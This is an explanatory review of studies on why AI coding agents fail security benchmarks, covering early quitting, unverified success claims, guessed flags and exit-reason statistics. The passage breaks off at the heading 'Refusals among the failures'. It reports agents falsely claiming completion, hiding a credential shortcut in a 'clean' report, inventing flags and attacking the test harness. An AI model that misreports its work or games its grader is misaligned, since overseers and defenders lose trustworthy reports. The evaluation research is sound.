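# How coding agents fail at security tasks: giving up early, claiming success without proof, and guessing answers

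## Security tasks, and three ways an agent can fail them

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands or edits code, reads the result and decides what to do next. Programmers use such agents to write software, and attacking software involves much of the same work, such as searching a large code base, running a program on odd inputs, and writing and debugging scripts. Researchers have therefore built many security tests for agents. Security firms use agents to look for weaknesses, and criminals and state-backed hackers have begun to use them too. The agents now succeed at a fair part of this work. When they fail, it is often in one of three ways: they stop or change approach too soon, report a success they have not checked, or submit an answer they have not worked out.

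### The loop

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs, describes the cycle in which an agent works. The model issues a tool call, for instance to run a program or a script. It reads the output, updates its understanding of the problem and repeats the process until it submits an answer or uses up its budget, which is the limit on money, time, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and enforces the limits. The transcript is the full record of one run, with the model's messages, its commands and their outputs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together.

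The caution applies strongly to giving up, because the harness determines whether an agent can stop at all. In the runs behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the agent had a Python tool, a command line, two tools for taking programs apart and a tool for submitting its answer. It had no way to quit, and a run ended when it submitted the right answer, overflowed its context window (the text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the harness added a message telling it to continue, so a model that had given up kept writing messages. The Institute's researchers had to identify giving up from long farewell notes and missing tool calls. Harnesses for everyday programming usually let the model end a run with a closing message, so giving up there results in a short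 run.

### Four kinds of task, and who checks them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a practice target that hides a secret string, the flag, which a solver should be able to reach only by breaking the target. A program checks the submitted string against the flag, so grading requires no human judgement. The designers also know that a solution exists, so an agent that declares the target secure is wrong. For Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced penetration tester solved all ten challenges before any agent tried them. However, a correct flag doesn't prove that the agent broke the target. One agent in that study submitted the correct flag without breaking the website, because a misconfigured test environment had left the flag in a database the agent could reach.

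Other tasks use flaws in real programs that the maintainers have since repaired. The agent receives the old source code and must produce a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers the vulnerability. The best-known collection, CyberGym, covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects and counts a PoC as a success if it reproduces the bug by crashing the program (*ExploitBench*, 2026). *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version, in which the agent gets the code without the known crashing input and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it within 90 minutes and $10. A verifier, a program outside the agent's control, tests whether the required effect occurred. In *CyberGym-E2E*, it runs the agent's input against the unrepaired program, which the researchers compile with extra checks for memory errors, and the agent cannot edit the test files.

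*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a crash into a working attack. The agent gets an input that already triggers the bug and must write an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. Each target generates its own flag, a secret string that only such code can read, so a model cannot recall it from its training data. A second agent then reads the transcript and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug or an easier one nearby. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs passed this check and counted as successes.

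Some benchmarks give credit for intermediate steps. *ExploitBench* divides exploitation into a series of stages and checks each one automatically. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses verifiers for five kinds of intermediate result in the Linux and Windows kernels, the cores of those operating systems. Exploit-building tasks often lack the CTF designer's guarantee that a solution exists. Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every bug and acknowledge that some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, so an agent that stops after reaching that conclusion may be right.

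Penetration testing is the most open-ended of these tasks. A tester plays the attacker against a whole system. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into gathering information, listing services and entry points, gaining access, and extending that access once inside. It also notes that a real system may contain no exploitable flaw. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several agents tested a university network of about 8,000 machines. Participants submitted written findings, which the researchers triaged with the university's IT staff and scored for technical difficulty and severity. In such a test, people decide afterwards whether each finding is real, nobody knows how many flaws remain, and the agent has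 to decide when it has finished. Checking a written finding is slower than checking a flag and relies more on the agent's own account.

### The three failures and their look-alikes

Two people who read the same transcript should give it the same label, so the definitions must be based on evidence they can both point to.

Premature abandonment means stopping before the goal is met while budget remains and untried options exist. A run that stops unsolved with budget left is an early termination, which the log is enough to establish. To call it premature, a reader also needs to name an option the agent didn't try, preferably one the agent had listed itself. Only another run can show whether that option would have worked.

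Refusing a task can be mistaken for giving up early. A model that declines to attack a target on safety grounds gives no evidence of how persistent it is, and Wang and colleagues count such cases separately. They recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, apart from the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a while, judged the bug unexploitable and stopped. One model in the UK AI Security Institute's runs typed its refusals into the flag-submission tool, so a careless count of the logs would include them as attempts at the flag. The Institute's terminology can also confuse the two, because it uses "eventual soft refusal" for a model that tries, then declares the task impossible or asks the user for help, which most readers would call giving up.

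An agent has not abandoned a task if the harness ends the run because the budget ran out. Shi and colleagues, however, classify premature abandonment as "resource exhaustion", along with runs that filled their context windows. It is better to separate the two, because an agent that abandons a task early still has resources left.

A false success is a run in which the agent reports completion but the outcome check fails. Anthropic's example is a booking agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" when the database may hold no reservation. The label doesn't depend on intent, so it applies whether the agent misread its output or invented a result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, sorts failed runs into false successes, honest failures (the agent admits it could not finish, or hands over to a person) and an ambiguous remainder.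 Human readers agreed with the automatic labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases. That is good agreement, but the sample left out the ambiguous runs, about a fifth of all failures, and closing messages about refunds are probably more uniform than security reports.

In a second set of tasks, Advani also excluded two agent designs that wrote "success" at the end of every completed run, whatever had happened. A claim of success is informative only if the agent could have reported something else. An agent that reports partial progress, such as "The program crashes, but I could not gain control of it", is not falsely claiming success if the program does crash.

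A guessed answer is one that the agent submits without an observation or derivation to support it. Guessing is not itself a fault, and testers do it routinely. For example, an agent may suppose that the owner never changed a default password, then test that hypothesis by trying the password and reading the site's reply. Even random inputs can be legitimate, since fuzzing, a standard technique, consists of feeding a program random data and watching for crashes. The agent fails when it submits a guess to the grader without testing it on the target. To label a run, a reader works backward from the submitted string, looking for output that contained it or steps that produce it.

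*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) quotes a model that announced with complete confidence that the flag was "f4k3_fl4g_d3c0d3d". The model continued with its invented interpretations after the system rejected a submission. A guess can also be right, for instance when the model remembers a published solution, and the verifier then records a success.

A single run can fail in more than one way. An agent that invents a flag, submits it, and claims success has both guessed an answer and claimed success without proof. It is therefore safer to check each transcript for all three failures than to assign it to just one.

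### One run, four endings

In an invented challenge, the flag is on a page that only an online shop's administrator may open. The agent has a command line, a tool that accepts one flag submission, and a budget of five dollars. It finds two places where the shop handles visitors' input carelessly. It tries to exploit the first twice, without success, and has now spent one dollar.

Suppose the agent tries the other place on its list. The administrator's page opens and the flag appears in the output. The agent submits the flag, and the verifier accepts it.

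Suppose instead the agent writes that the shop seems well protected, recommends a manual review and stops. It still has four dollars left to spend and hasn't started the second item on its list.

The agent might instead try the first place a third time, get back a page headed "Welcome", and report that it has gained administrator access and completed the challenge. Every customer sees that page after logging in, which the agent could have confirmed with one more command.

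In the last version, the agent's instructions describe what a flag looks like. The agent makes up a string in that format from the shop's name and the word "admin", and submits it as its best attempt. The verifier rejects it and the run ends.

| Ending | Final message | Flag submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Flag found | Correct, copied from the page | 1 |
| Abandoned | No weakness found | None | 0 |
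| Falsely reported solved | Administrator access gained | None | 0 |
| Made-up flag | Best attempt submitted | Wrong, with no source in the transcript | 0 |

The solve rate, the share of challenges whose flag the agent captures, uses only the last column. Suppose three agents each solve 40 of 100 challenges. On the other 60, the first gives up, the second claims to have solved them, and the third submits invented flags. All three score 40%. Repeating the runs does not help, because pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k independent runs, also counts only outcomes. Benkraouda and colleagues make the same complaint about reverse engineering, where a run that recovers a program's core algorithm but stalls one step short of the answer scores zero, the same as a run that fails to read the file.

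### Who needs to know which zero it was

Evaluators use these scores to estimate what a model can do, often before its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. The model that typed refusals into the submission tool did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so the Institute could not say whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

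Giving up is harder to interpret than refusing, because an early stop alone does not show whether the model lacked the ability to finish. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 successful exploits and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced 15. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often stopped early, so its score may understate its ability. But a model may also stop because it cannot work out how to continue, which is a lack of ability.

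For a defender who relies on an agent's report, the worst failure is one that looks like a success. Advani observes that false success spreads silently, since no crash or refusal alerts anyone. In security work, a false finding takes somebody hours to check, and a repair that was reported but never made leaves the vulnerability open. The risk is larger outside CTFs, where Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents without a flag to aim for produced more false alarms and exaggerated minor findings. An abandoned run does little harm if the agent states plainly that it stopped after two attempts, but if it reports that the shop is secure, the defender is left with a claim that no verifier has tested.

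The right remedy depends on how the agent failed. Deng and colleagues read 200 failed runs and separated those caused by missing tools or knowledge from those in which the agent had the tools it needed but planned badly. Adding tool documentation raised one agent's completion rate on web challenges from 27% to 38%, but better tools do little for bad planning. The shop's three failures also need different remedies. A larger budget won't help an agent that quits with 80% of its budget unspent. A harness that accepts "done" only when a verifier agrees would catch the false report but wouldn't help the agent that quits. An instruction never to give up might help that agent, but it might well lead the agent that guesses to invent more flags.

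## What researchers find when they read the transcripts

Several teams have read transcripts of failed security tasks to learn why the agents failed, and sorted the failures into categories. They describe agents that quit after a few failed ideas and agents that claimed success without checking, but they seldom say how often either happened. They also disagree about the main cause of failure. Some mostly saw agents that never recognised the vulnerability, while others mostly saw agents that attacked the right one but could not finish.

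### How readers make the categories

Many of the transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute collected ran to more than 10,000 words, so researchers usually read a sample. Deng and colleagues sampled 40 failed runs from each of five penetration-testing systems, distributed proportionally across their benchmarks. The sample size determines which failures a reader is likely to see. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, reading 20 randomly chosen transcripts gives about a one-in-three chance of seeing it, while reading 200 gives a 98% chance.

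Deng and colleagues then used open coding, in which readers start without a list of categories. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, describes the procedure. Experts independently read whole runs and wrote down the failures they noticed. They grouped and split these notes until further reading turned up no new kind of failure. Three experts then labelled the same 50 of the 800 runs and revised the category definitions until they agreed.

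A second reader shows whether the categories mean the same thing to somebody else. Raw agreement can mislead, because two readers who each stick the same popular label on 90% of runs at random will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two readers agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters agreed on 29 of 30 failures, a kappa of 0.957, which the researchers credit to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour. The first round of labelling in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reached only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and readers interpreted the finer categories differently. On this evidence, "stopped after two attempts"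 should be easier to label consistently than "lacked domain knowledge". Readers can also compare the step at which they think a run went wrong, as they did in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which covers agents that repair ordinary software bugs.

Raters can also label security transcripts consistently, but the work is slow. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), four raters shared 60 CTF transcripts so that two people read each one. Their agreement, measured by mean kappa, was 0.78. A transcript often took several hours at first and later just under an hour. But these raters were marking progress, such as whether the agent had recovered a password, which is easier to see than the reason it stopped. None of the security studies below that label causes gives an agreement figure.

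### CyberGym-E2E: 200 runs of one agent

Shi and colleagues built their benchmark from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. The benchmark contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects, mainly memory errors in C and C++ code. The median project has over 600,000 lines, and the median repair changes seven lines. An automated pipeline prepared the tasks, and a human expert then checked the tests for each one and rejected about a quarter.

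The benchmark has two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program, along with the crash log, and only has to repair the bug. In the harder end-to-end setting, the agent starts with only the code and the build tools, and must also produce an input that crashes the program. Once that input has crashed the unrepaired program, the verifier checks that the repair stops the crash and that the project's own tests still pass. It also uses the original crashing input to see whether the agent repaired the bug the researchers had in mind or a different one, though either counts as a success.

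Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 82.3% of the first 615 tasks in the patch-only setting and 19.2% end to end. Newer models have narrowed that gap (GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% and 65.9% on all 920 tasks), so the failures Shi and colleagues describe are those of an older model. They randomly sampled 200 runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. At a solve rate of 19.2%, about 160 of those runs would be failures, but the researchers don't report the actual number.

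Researchers who read the transcripts sort the failures into three groups. In the first, the agent doesn't understand the vulnerability. It either finds the faulty code but can't work out how the program's input reaches it, or lacks specialised knowledge, such as how to emulate a processor. In the second, which often accompanies the first, the agent tries arbitrary inputs without analysing the code or learning from the results. This is a poor way to search, but it is different from submitting a guess as the answer.

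The third group, resource exhaustion, combines full context windows with premature abandonment, where the agent ends a run after a few failed hypotheses. Shi and colleagues say agents often quit this way because the vulnerability was described vaguely, which is puzzling because the end-to-end instructions don't describe it at all. For the whole group, they suggest better management of the context window and more targeted search tools. These remedies also suit an agent that filled its context window better than one that quit.

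The researchers use a separate heading, "adversarial behavior", for agents that claimed a successful repair without verifying it, and for agents that emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the failed checks. The end-to-end instructions tell the agent to run a named validation script on both its input and its repair, so an agent that claimed success without verification had ignored a test it could have run. The heading suggests intent, but readers cannot establish intent from a closing message alone.

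Shi and colleagues show that this agent sometimes abandoned tasks and sometimes claimed success without verifying it. They don't report how often any of these categories occurred, how many people read the runs, or how well the readers agreed. The budget gives a rough upper bound on quitting early, because more than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 limit. The agent can therefore have quit early in fewer than half of the runs with that limit.

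### Finding the bug and finishing the attack

*Watching Agents Work*, by Tarun Koyalwar (2026) of the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, examines where agents' runs break down. The study tested Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models on 60 web targets, without source code or hints. Six of the targets turned out to be broken, which left 54.

Koyalwar read every failure by hand against the raw logs. The agent failed to find the bug in one case, while in 46 it attacked the right bug but could not complete the attack. The stated total is 54, which leaves seven failures unexplained, and because there were also 54 targets, it isn't clear whether the total counts runs or targets. Neither problem is big enough to reverse the imbalance.

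In individual cases, agents had the right idea or information but still could not finish the attack. One agent named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of one badly encoded character. A third read the right server name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. Koyalwar concludes that these models seldom fail because they lack knowledge, but cannot yet say whether they were unable to carry out the attack or would have managed it on another try. Two ways of measuring the split between these explanations gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

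In most successful runs, the model looked at part of a site, guessed that it had a particular type of vulnerability, and tested for that type. A methodical tester would have surveyed the whole site first. Koyalwar found that the model's approach almost always worked, and that it was cheaper and faster than a systematic search. This differs from guessing an answer because the model tested its hypothesis. The practice targets suit this approach because each has a planted flaw.

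Koyalwar also read transcripts of successful runs. In one, the agent had a working attack by the sixth turn, but at the eleventh it found an exposed credential and used that to take the flag. Its final report described a clean solve and left out the credential. The run received full marks despite the same kind of selective reporting that Shi and colleagues saw. Other agents attacked the test harness, most often on challenges that had no solution. Koyalwar attributes this to models looking for another target when they cannot find the intended route and are not allowed to give up.

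The audit had a single reader, and a vendor has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. The supporting data are in a conference talk, not the published text. But an independent study of a different kind of target has findings consistent with the audit's. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026) tested agents on 28 challenges that require breaking a compiled program, all from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex, OpenAI's harness, with GPT-5.3 each had three one-hour attempts per challenge. Two specialists with at least five years' experience independently marked the last stage each failed run had completed, then settled their differences by discussion.

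| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Learned where the program sits in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

The big drop comes at the middle stage. Operating systems load programs at random addresses as a defence, and an attacker usually has to discover those addresses before taking control. Some agents skipped this stage, tried to go straight from the bug to the final goal, and had to redesign the attack when it crashed. Others had damaged the program's memory at an earlier step without noticing, and kept retrying an approach that could no longer work. When the researchers doubled the time limit, the totals rose to 16 and 23, so lack of time explains part of the shortfall.

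Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, reach the opposite conclusion about web targets. They chose 30 challenges whose designers had not published the solutions, and solved all of them by hand to judge how far each agent got. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 19, as did each of three agents they had built around GPT-5. In the most elaborate of these, a planner explores the site and writes a plan of attack, which other components carry out. The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 challenges, and the agent captured the flag in 19 of those. By this count, the planner missed the vulnerability in seven of the agent's eleven failures.

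The choice of targets probably explains much of the disagreement. Bouchari and colleagues included flaws in the rules of an application, such as a shop whose checkout lets a customer skip a step. These flaws have no familiar signature, and the agents kept looking for standard technical errors. Koyalwar's models were also newer. The evidence suggests that execution is the weaker point for current agents on targets with well-known types of bug, but it doesn't support the general claim that agents know what to do and only fail to do it.

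Three of the 30 challenges needed a web browser, which none of the agents had, so some of the failures had nothing to do with the model. A reader who didn't know that could easily have recorded those failures as weak execution.

Bouchari and colleagues found that their simplest agent tended to leave a promising lead for a list of irrelevant checks, a habit they call "scholar-like enumeration". In one failed run, it had found a way past a site's filter by step 31, but it then searched the site's image files for a hidden flag and still hadn't used the discovery when the run ended at step 50. In another run, it confirmed a usable flaw at step 9, spent several steps on unrelated pages, then returned to the flaw and captured the flag. The habit wastes effort but doesn't always cause failure, which the researchers could see only because they had also kept the successful transcript.

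Bouchari and colleagues told all their agents to give up if they believed a challenge was unsolvable. The agent with a planner tended to quit failed runs after about 40 of its 50 steps, which the researchers regard as an improvement because it saves money on hopeless attempts. Shi and colleagues count quitting as a failure. Whether an agent quit too early depends on what it had left to try, which neither study reports for individual runs.

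### CTFJudge: a model as the reader

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) replaced the human reader with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels transcripts. In their system, CTFJudge, one model summarises an expert's published solution and another summarises the agent's run. A third compares the summaries and, if the agent failed, labels the run with one or more of 21 preset reasons. Across seven models and 50 challenges, the most common label was a gap in knowledge or domain expertise, followed by failure to develop the exploit and insufficient reconnaissance.

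The top reason, missing knowledge, conflicts with Koyalwar's finding that it was rare. Shao and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which may well have known less. Their method could also overcount missing knowledge, because a judge given an expert's solution can classify any missing step that way. They don't report comparing the judge's reasons with a human reader's.

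Al-Kaswan and colleagues show why that comparison is needed. They too had one model summarise each run and another label the summary, then compared the labels with those of human raters. Depending on the pair of models, kappa ranged from −0.33, which is worse than chance, to 0.72. Every pair that used one particular model for the summaries scored below zero, probably because its summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence. The labels covered only how far each run had progressed, which should be easier to judge than why it failed.

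An example from Shao and colleagues shows that how a failure is classified can depend on what the reader is looking for. An agent had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and read the flag from it. It drew the code correctly and tried two tools to scan it, but neither worked in its environment, so it stopped. The researchers call this an environmental failure. A reader looking for premature abandonment would ask whether the agent could have read the image another way.

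### What the lists include and leave out

| Study | Stopping or switching too soon | Unproved or misleading claims | Guessing | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Quits after a few failed hypotheses | Unverified success, selective reporting | Arbitrary inputs | None |
| Deng and colleagues | No category | No category | No category | For every category |
| Koyalwar | Names the right technique, does something else | A solve that hid its real route | Guesses at the type of bug, mostly right | Discovery against execution |
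| Bouchari and colleagues | Drops a working lead | No category | No category | Recognition against execution |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | No category | No category | No category | By last stage completed |
| Shao and colleagues | Not among the reasons named | Not among the reasons named | Not among the reasons named | Reasons ranked by frequency |

Only Shi and colleagues have categories for both giving up and claiming success without proof, and nobody has one for unsupported answers. These gaps partly reflect how the tasks are graded. In a CTF, the flag check shows whether the agent succeeded, so researchers studying why it failed have little reason to record what its last message claimed. The Institute's readers did notice unsupported answers, and found that two of its nine models submitted fewer improbable flags than the others.

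A behaviour can therefore occur in a study that has no category for it. Suppose an agent finds a bug, fails twice to learn the program's addresses and stops with most of its budget left. Fujiwara and colleagues would record the last stage it completed, CTFJudge might label the run a failure to develop the exploit, and Shi and colleagues could call it premature abandonment. All three labels would be correct. Deng and colleagues' percentages add up to 100, which implies that they gave each run only one label. If so, their figures leave out any second failure in the same run.

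### How far hand reading can be trusted

Reading transcripts by hand is useful because it shows in detail why runs fail. No score would have revealed the 24 requests to the wrong server, a detail that suggests a specific repair. But a habit seen in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones, as the scholar-like agent's second run illustrates. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which the familiar link between long runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty. Someone who had read only the failed runs would probably have blamed their length.

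These transcript reviews give little evidence of how common each failure is. The Institute's staff began by reading failed transcripts from ten tasks. They noted that one model wavered between approaches and that another wrote that it had exhausted every option. They later acknowledged the need for a tighter protocol, with a sampling procedure that could put bounds on how common each feature was. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also mention that some agents gave up prematurely, but don't say how many.

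Deng and colleagues do give frequencies, but the same agents would have produced different ones on a different mix of tasks. In 16% of their 200 failed runs, the agent committed too early to one line of attack and missed easier ones, which is closer to the opposite of giving up. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. The choice of tasks matters more. On short web challenges, 68% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge, whereas on a simulated company network 79% came from poor planning.

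What readers can find also depends on what the log contains. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises researchers to confirm that their logs are complete before building categories, and names missing context as the most common obstacle. Logs of attack agents often lack the reasoning. Koyalwar could explain many of the open models' unintended solves because the log included their full reasoning. Anthropic's models supplied only summaries, which left out most of what the audit needed. One of the Institute's models wrote no commentary in more than three-quarters of its messages.

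When a model's reasoning is hidden, some of the three failures are harder to identify than others. A reader can still catch a false claim of success by comparing the final message with the verifier's result. Giving up early is harder to identify because the best evidence of an untried option is the agent's own list of ideas, which may not appear in the transcript. A guessed answer is also hard to confirm, because even when nothing in the logged commands and outputs produced the answer, the model may have derived it correctly in its hidden reasoning.

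## Counting how runs end

Researchers can read transcripts to learn why particular runs failed, but they seldom learn how often such failures happen. They can measure frequency with less work by counting exit reasons. An exit reason is the event that ended a run, such as a correct flag or an exhausted budget. A harness has to detect most of these events anyway, so researchers can count hundreds of endings without reading the transcripts. The counts show that some models quit far more often than others, but not whether quitting was a mistake.

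### What a log can settle

In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a harness that records giving up as a tool call, which makes it easy to count. One model, the planner, explores the challenge and hands single tasks to other models, which report back. Only the planner can submit a flag or call the tool for giving up, named Giveup. A run ends when the planner submits the right flag, calls Giveup or uses up its 30 rounds of conversation, when the models' combined cost reaches $3, or when something crashes.

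Without such a tool, the log may record only that the model sent a closing message and requested no further action. Someone then has to read the message to learn whether the agent conceded, refused, asked for help or claimed success. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer software, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of completion and only six reached the step limit. These were not security tasks, but the results show that an agent that stops early can do so because it has falsely claimed success.

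| Exit reason | What the log shows | What may still need a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The verifier accepted the result | Whether the agent broke the target as intended |
| Gave up | A give-up call, or a closing message with budget left | Whether the message concedes, refuses or claims success |
| Budget spent | Money, tokens or calls at the limit | Whether the agent was still making progress |
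| Round limit | Number of turns at the limit | Whether the agent was still making progress |
| Error | A crash or a failed connection | Whether the agent caused it |
| Refusal | A notice from the provider's filter, or a written apology | Whether the apology is a refusal or an admission of defeat |

Some studies add categories that don't appear in any log. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a paper on penetration-testing agents, records a "stall" when a run ends unsolved after a long period without progress. Identifying a stall requires a structured review of the transcript.

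Studies also treat errors differently. *Big Enough to Break Out* doesn't count aborted trials as agent failures, and *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) repeats any attempt that a server fault interrupted. Other studies count errors as failures. The same agent could therefore have a higher rate of giving up in a study that removes errors than in one that keeps them.

### D-CIPHER in early 2025

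Udeshi and colleagues ran five models on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of 200 past competition challenges. They published exit reasons as shares of all runs, including successful ones, which are converted here to shares of failed runs. GPT-4o gave up in 145 of its 179 failed runs (81%) and GPT-4 Turbo in 153 of 187 (82%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up in only 45 of 162 (28%) and usually continued until it reached the cost limit.

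Claude 3.5 Sonnet also solved the most challenges, 19% compared with 10.5% for GPT-4o, and the researchers think its persistence probably helped. But on web challenges it gave up in 10 of 19 runs and solved one, which Udeshi and colleagues interpret as a gap in its ability. A model's overall rate of giving up therefore depends partly on the mix of challenges.

### Reveree: nine models in one harness

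Benkraouda and colleagues later ran nine newer models in the D-CIPHER harness without changing its tools or environment, so that differences in outcome would come from the model or the prompt. Of the 88 reverse-engineering challenges they used, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for school students, and 61, mostly harder, came from the NYU collection. Four models ran with four prompting strategies, and the other five ran with only the default prompt. Each combination of model and prompt attempted each challenge once.

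Of the 852 failed runs, 50% used up the budget, 25% ended when the agent gave up, and 19% reached the planner's round limit. Tool errors ended another 4%, and the remaining 2% timed out or were killed.

The 25% of failures that ended in giving up came mostly from Codex (the model GPT-5.3-Codex, not OpenAI's harness of the same name), which gave up in 98% of its failures. The published solve rates imply that Codex had about 180 of the 852 failures, and so more than four-fifths of the give-ups. GPT-5.4 accounts for nearly all the rest. Most of the Claude models ran out of budget instead, Sonnet 4.5 in 95% of its failures and Opus 4.7 in 85%. Haiku 4.5 often reached the round limit, and errors ended 37% of Opus 4.5's failed runs.

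GPT-5 gave up in 2% of its failed runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4. The share of failures that reached the round limit fell from 26% to at most 3%, while the share that exhausted the budget barely changed. GPT-5.4 apparently quit in the kind of run that GPT-5 would have continued to the last round. Its solve rate was also about six percentage points lower, but quitting may not be the cause, because each of its steps cost more and it reached the $3 limit after fewer turns.

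A spending limit hides some cases of giving up. If a run stops at $3, we can't tell whether the model would have quit at $4. Models that are cheap to run have more chances to quit before they reach the limit, and with a larger budget, some of the runs that hit the limit would probably have ended with the model giving up. GPT-5's 2% therefore shows only that it rarely quit within these limits.

Benkraouda and colleagues also measured how far each run got through eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. Scripts checked the stages that leave a trace in the log. An LLM judge assessed the stages that require understanding, without seeing whether the run succeeded. With the default prompt, Codex reached 62% of the stages on average, more than any other model, but captured the flag in 45% of runs, fewer than any other. Opus 4.7 reached 56% of the stages and solved 62%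 of the challenges.

The average is weak evidence that Codex quit just short of the answer, because it counts every stage reached, and a model that finds a shortcut to the flag scores lower than one that works through the whole program. On the picoCTF challenges, failed runs covered more stages than successful ones, 69% against 65%. Some of Codex's transcripts, which the researchers read by hand, are better evidence. In them, Codex used the tools well and wrote working scripts, but stalled before turning that work into a flag.

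### KEX-bench: early stops on kernel tasks

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* introduces KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks (25 on Linux and 20 on Windows) built from 40 known vulnerabilities. Each task requires the agent to produce one building block of an attack, such as a controlled write to kernel memory. Eleven pairings of harness and model attempted every task in two settings. In the first, the agent received a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. In the second, it also received a reference proof of concept. Each run was limited to 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows.

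The researchers gave three labels to failed runs without a PoC. "Incorrect exploit logic" means the agent's code ran but never reached the bug. "Crash without primitive" means the code triggered a fault but not the required effect. "Early termination" means the agent stopped with calls left and the task unsolved. In the appendix's counts, every failed run has one of the first two labels, which record how far the agent got. Early termination is an additional label that records how the run ended.

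| Harness | Model | Linux failures that stopped early | Windows failures that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 25 | 20 of 20 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 19 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 Mini | 20 of 24 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 22 of 22 | 17 of 19 |
| OpenCode | Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 20 |
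| OpenCode | Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 25 | 20 of 20 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.4 Mini | 23 of 25 | 20 of 20 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.5 | 24 of 25 | 20 of 20 |
| OpenCode | Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 25 | 20 of 20 |

Of the 458 failed runs, 356 (78%) stopped early. The weakest models almost always stopped early, while Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, rarely did.

GPT-5.3-Codex stopped early in 39 of its 41 failures on the kernel tasks, and it gave up in 98% of its failures in the D-CIPHER harness. The two studies used different harnesses, tasks and kinds of budget, so this tendency probably comes from the model. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, giving up in 24% of its failures in D-CIPHER but stopping early in 31 of its 39 failures on the kernel tasks.

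All 22 of GPT-5.3-Codex's failed Linux runs stopped early, and 14 of them had already produced a crash. In those 14 runs, the agent had a concrete lead and calls left to pursue it, so they are among the strongest candidates in the counts for giving up too early.

Early stopping was also common when agents had a reference PoC. Of the failed runs, 178 of 195 on Linux and 158 of 187 on Windows ended before using 90% of the call limit. Agents had tried the verifier at least once in 130 of those 178 Linux runs and 37 of those 158 Windows runs. The 90% threshold is approximate because the harness didn't count every logged call toward the limit.

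An agent that never used the verifier skipped an obvious step, but submitting something would have told it little if it had no working code to test. Without a PoC, the Windows agents seldom caused even a crash, so many of them may have had nothing worth submitting.

### Refusals among the failures

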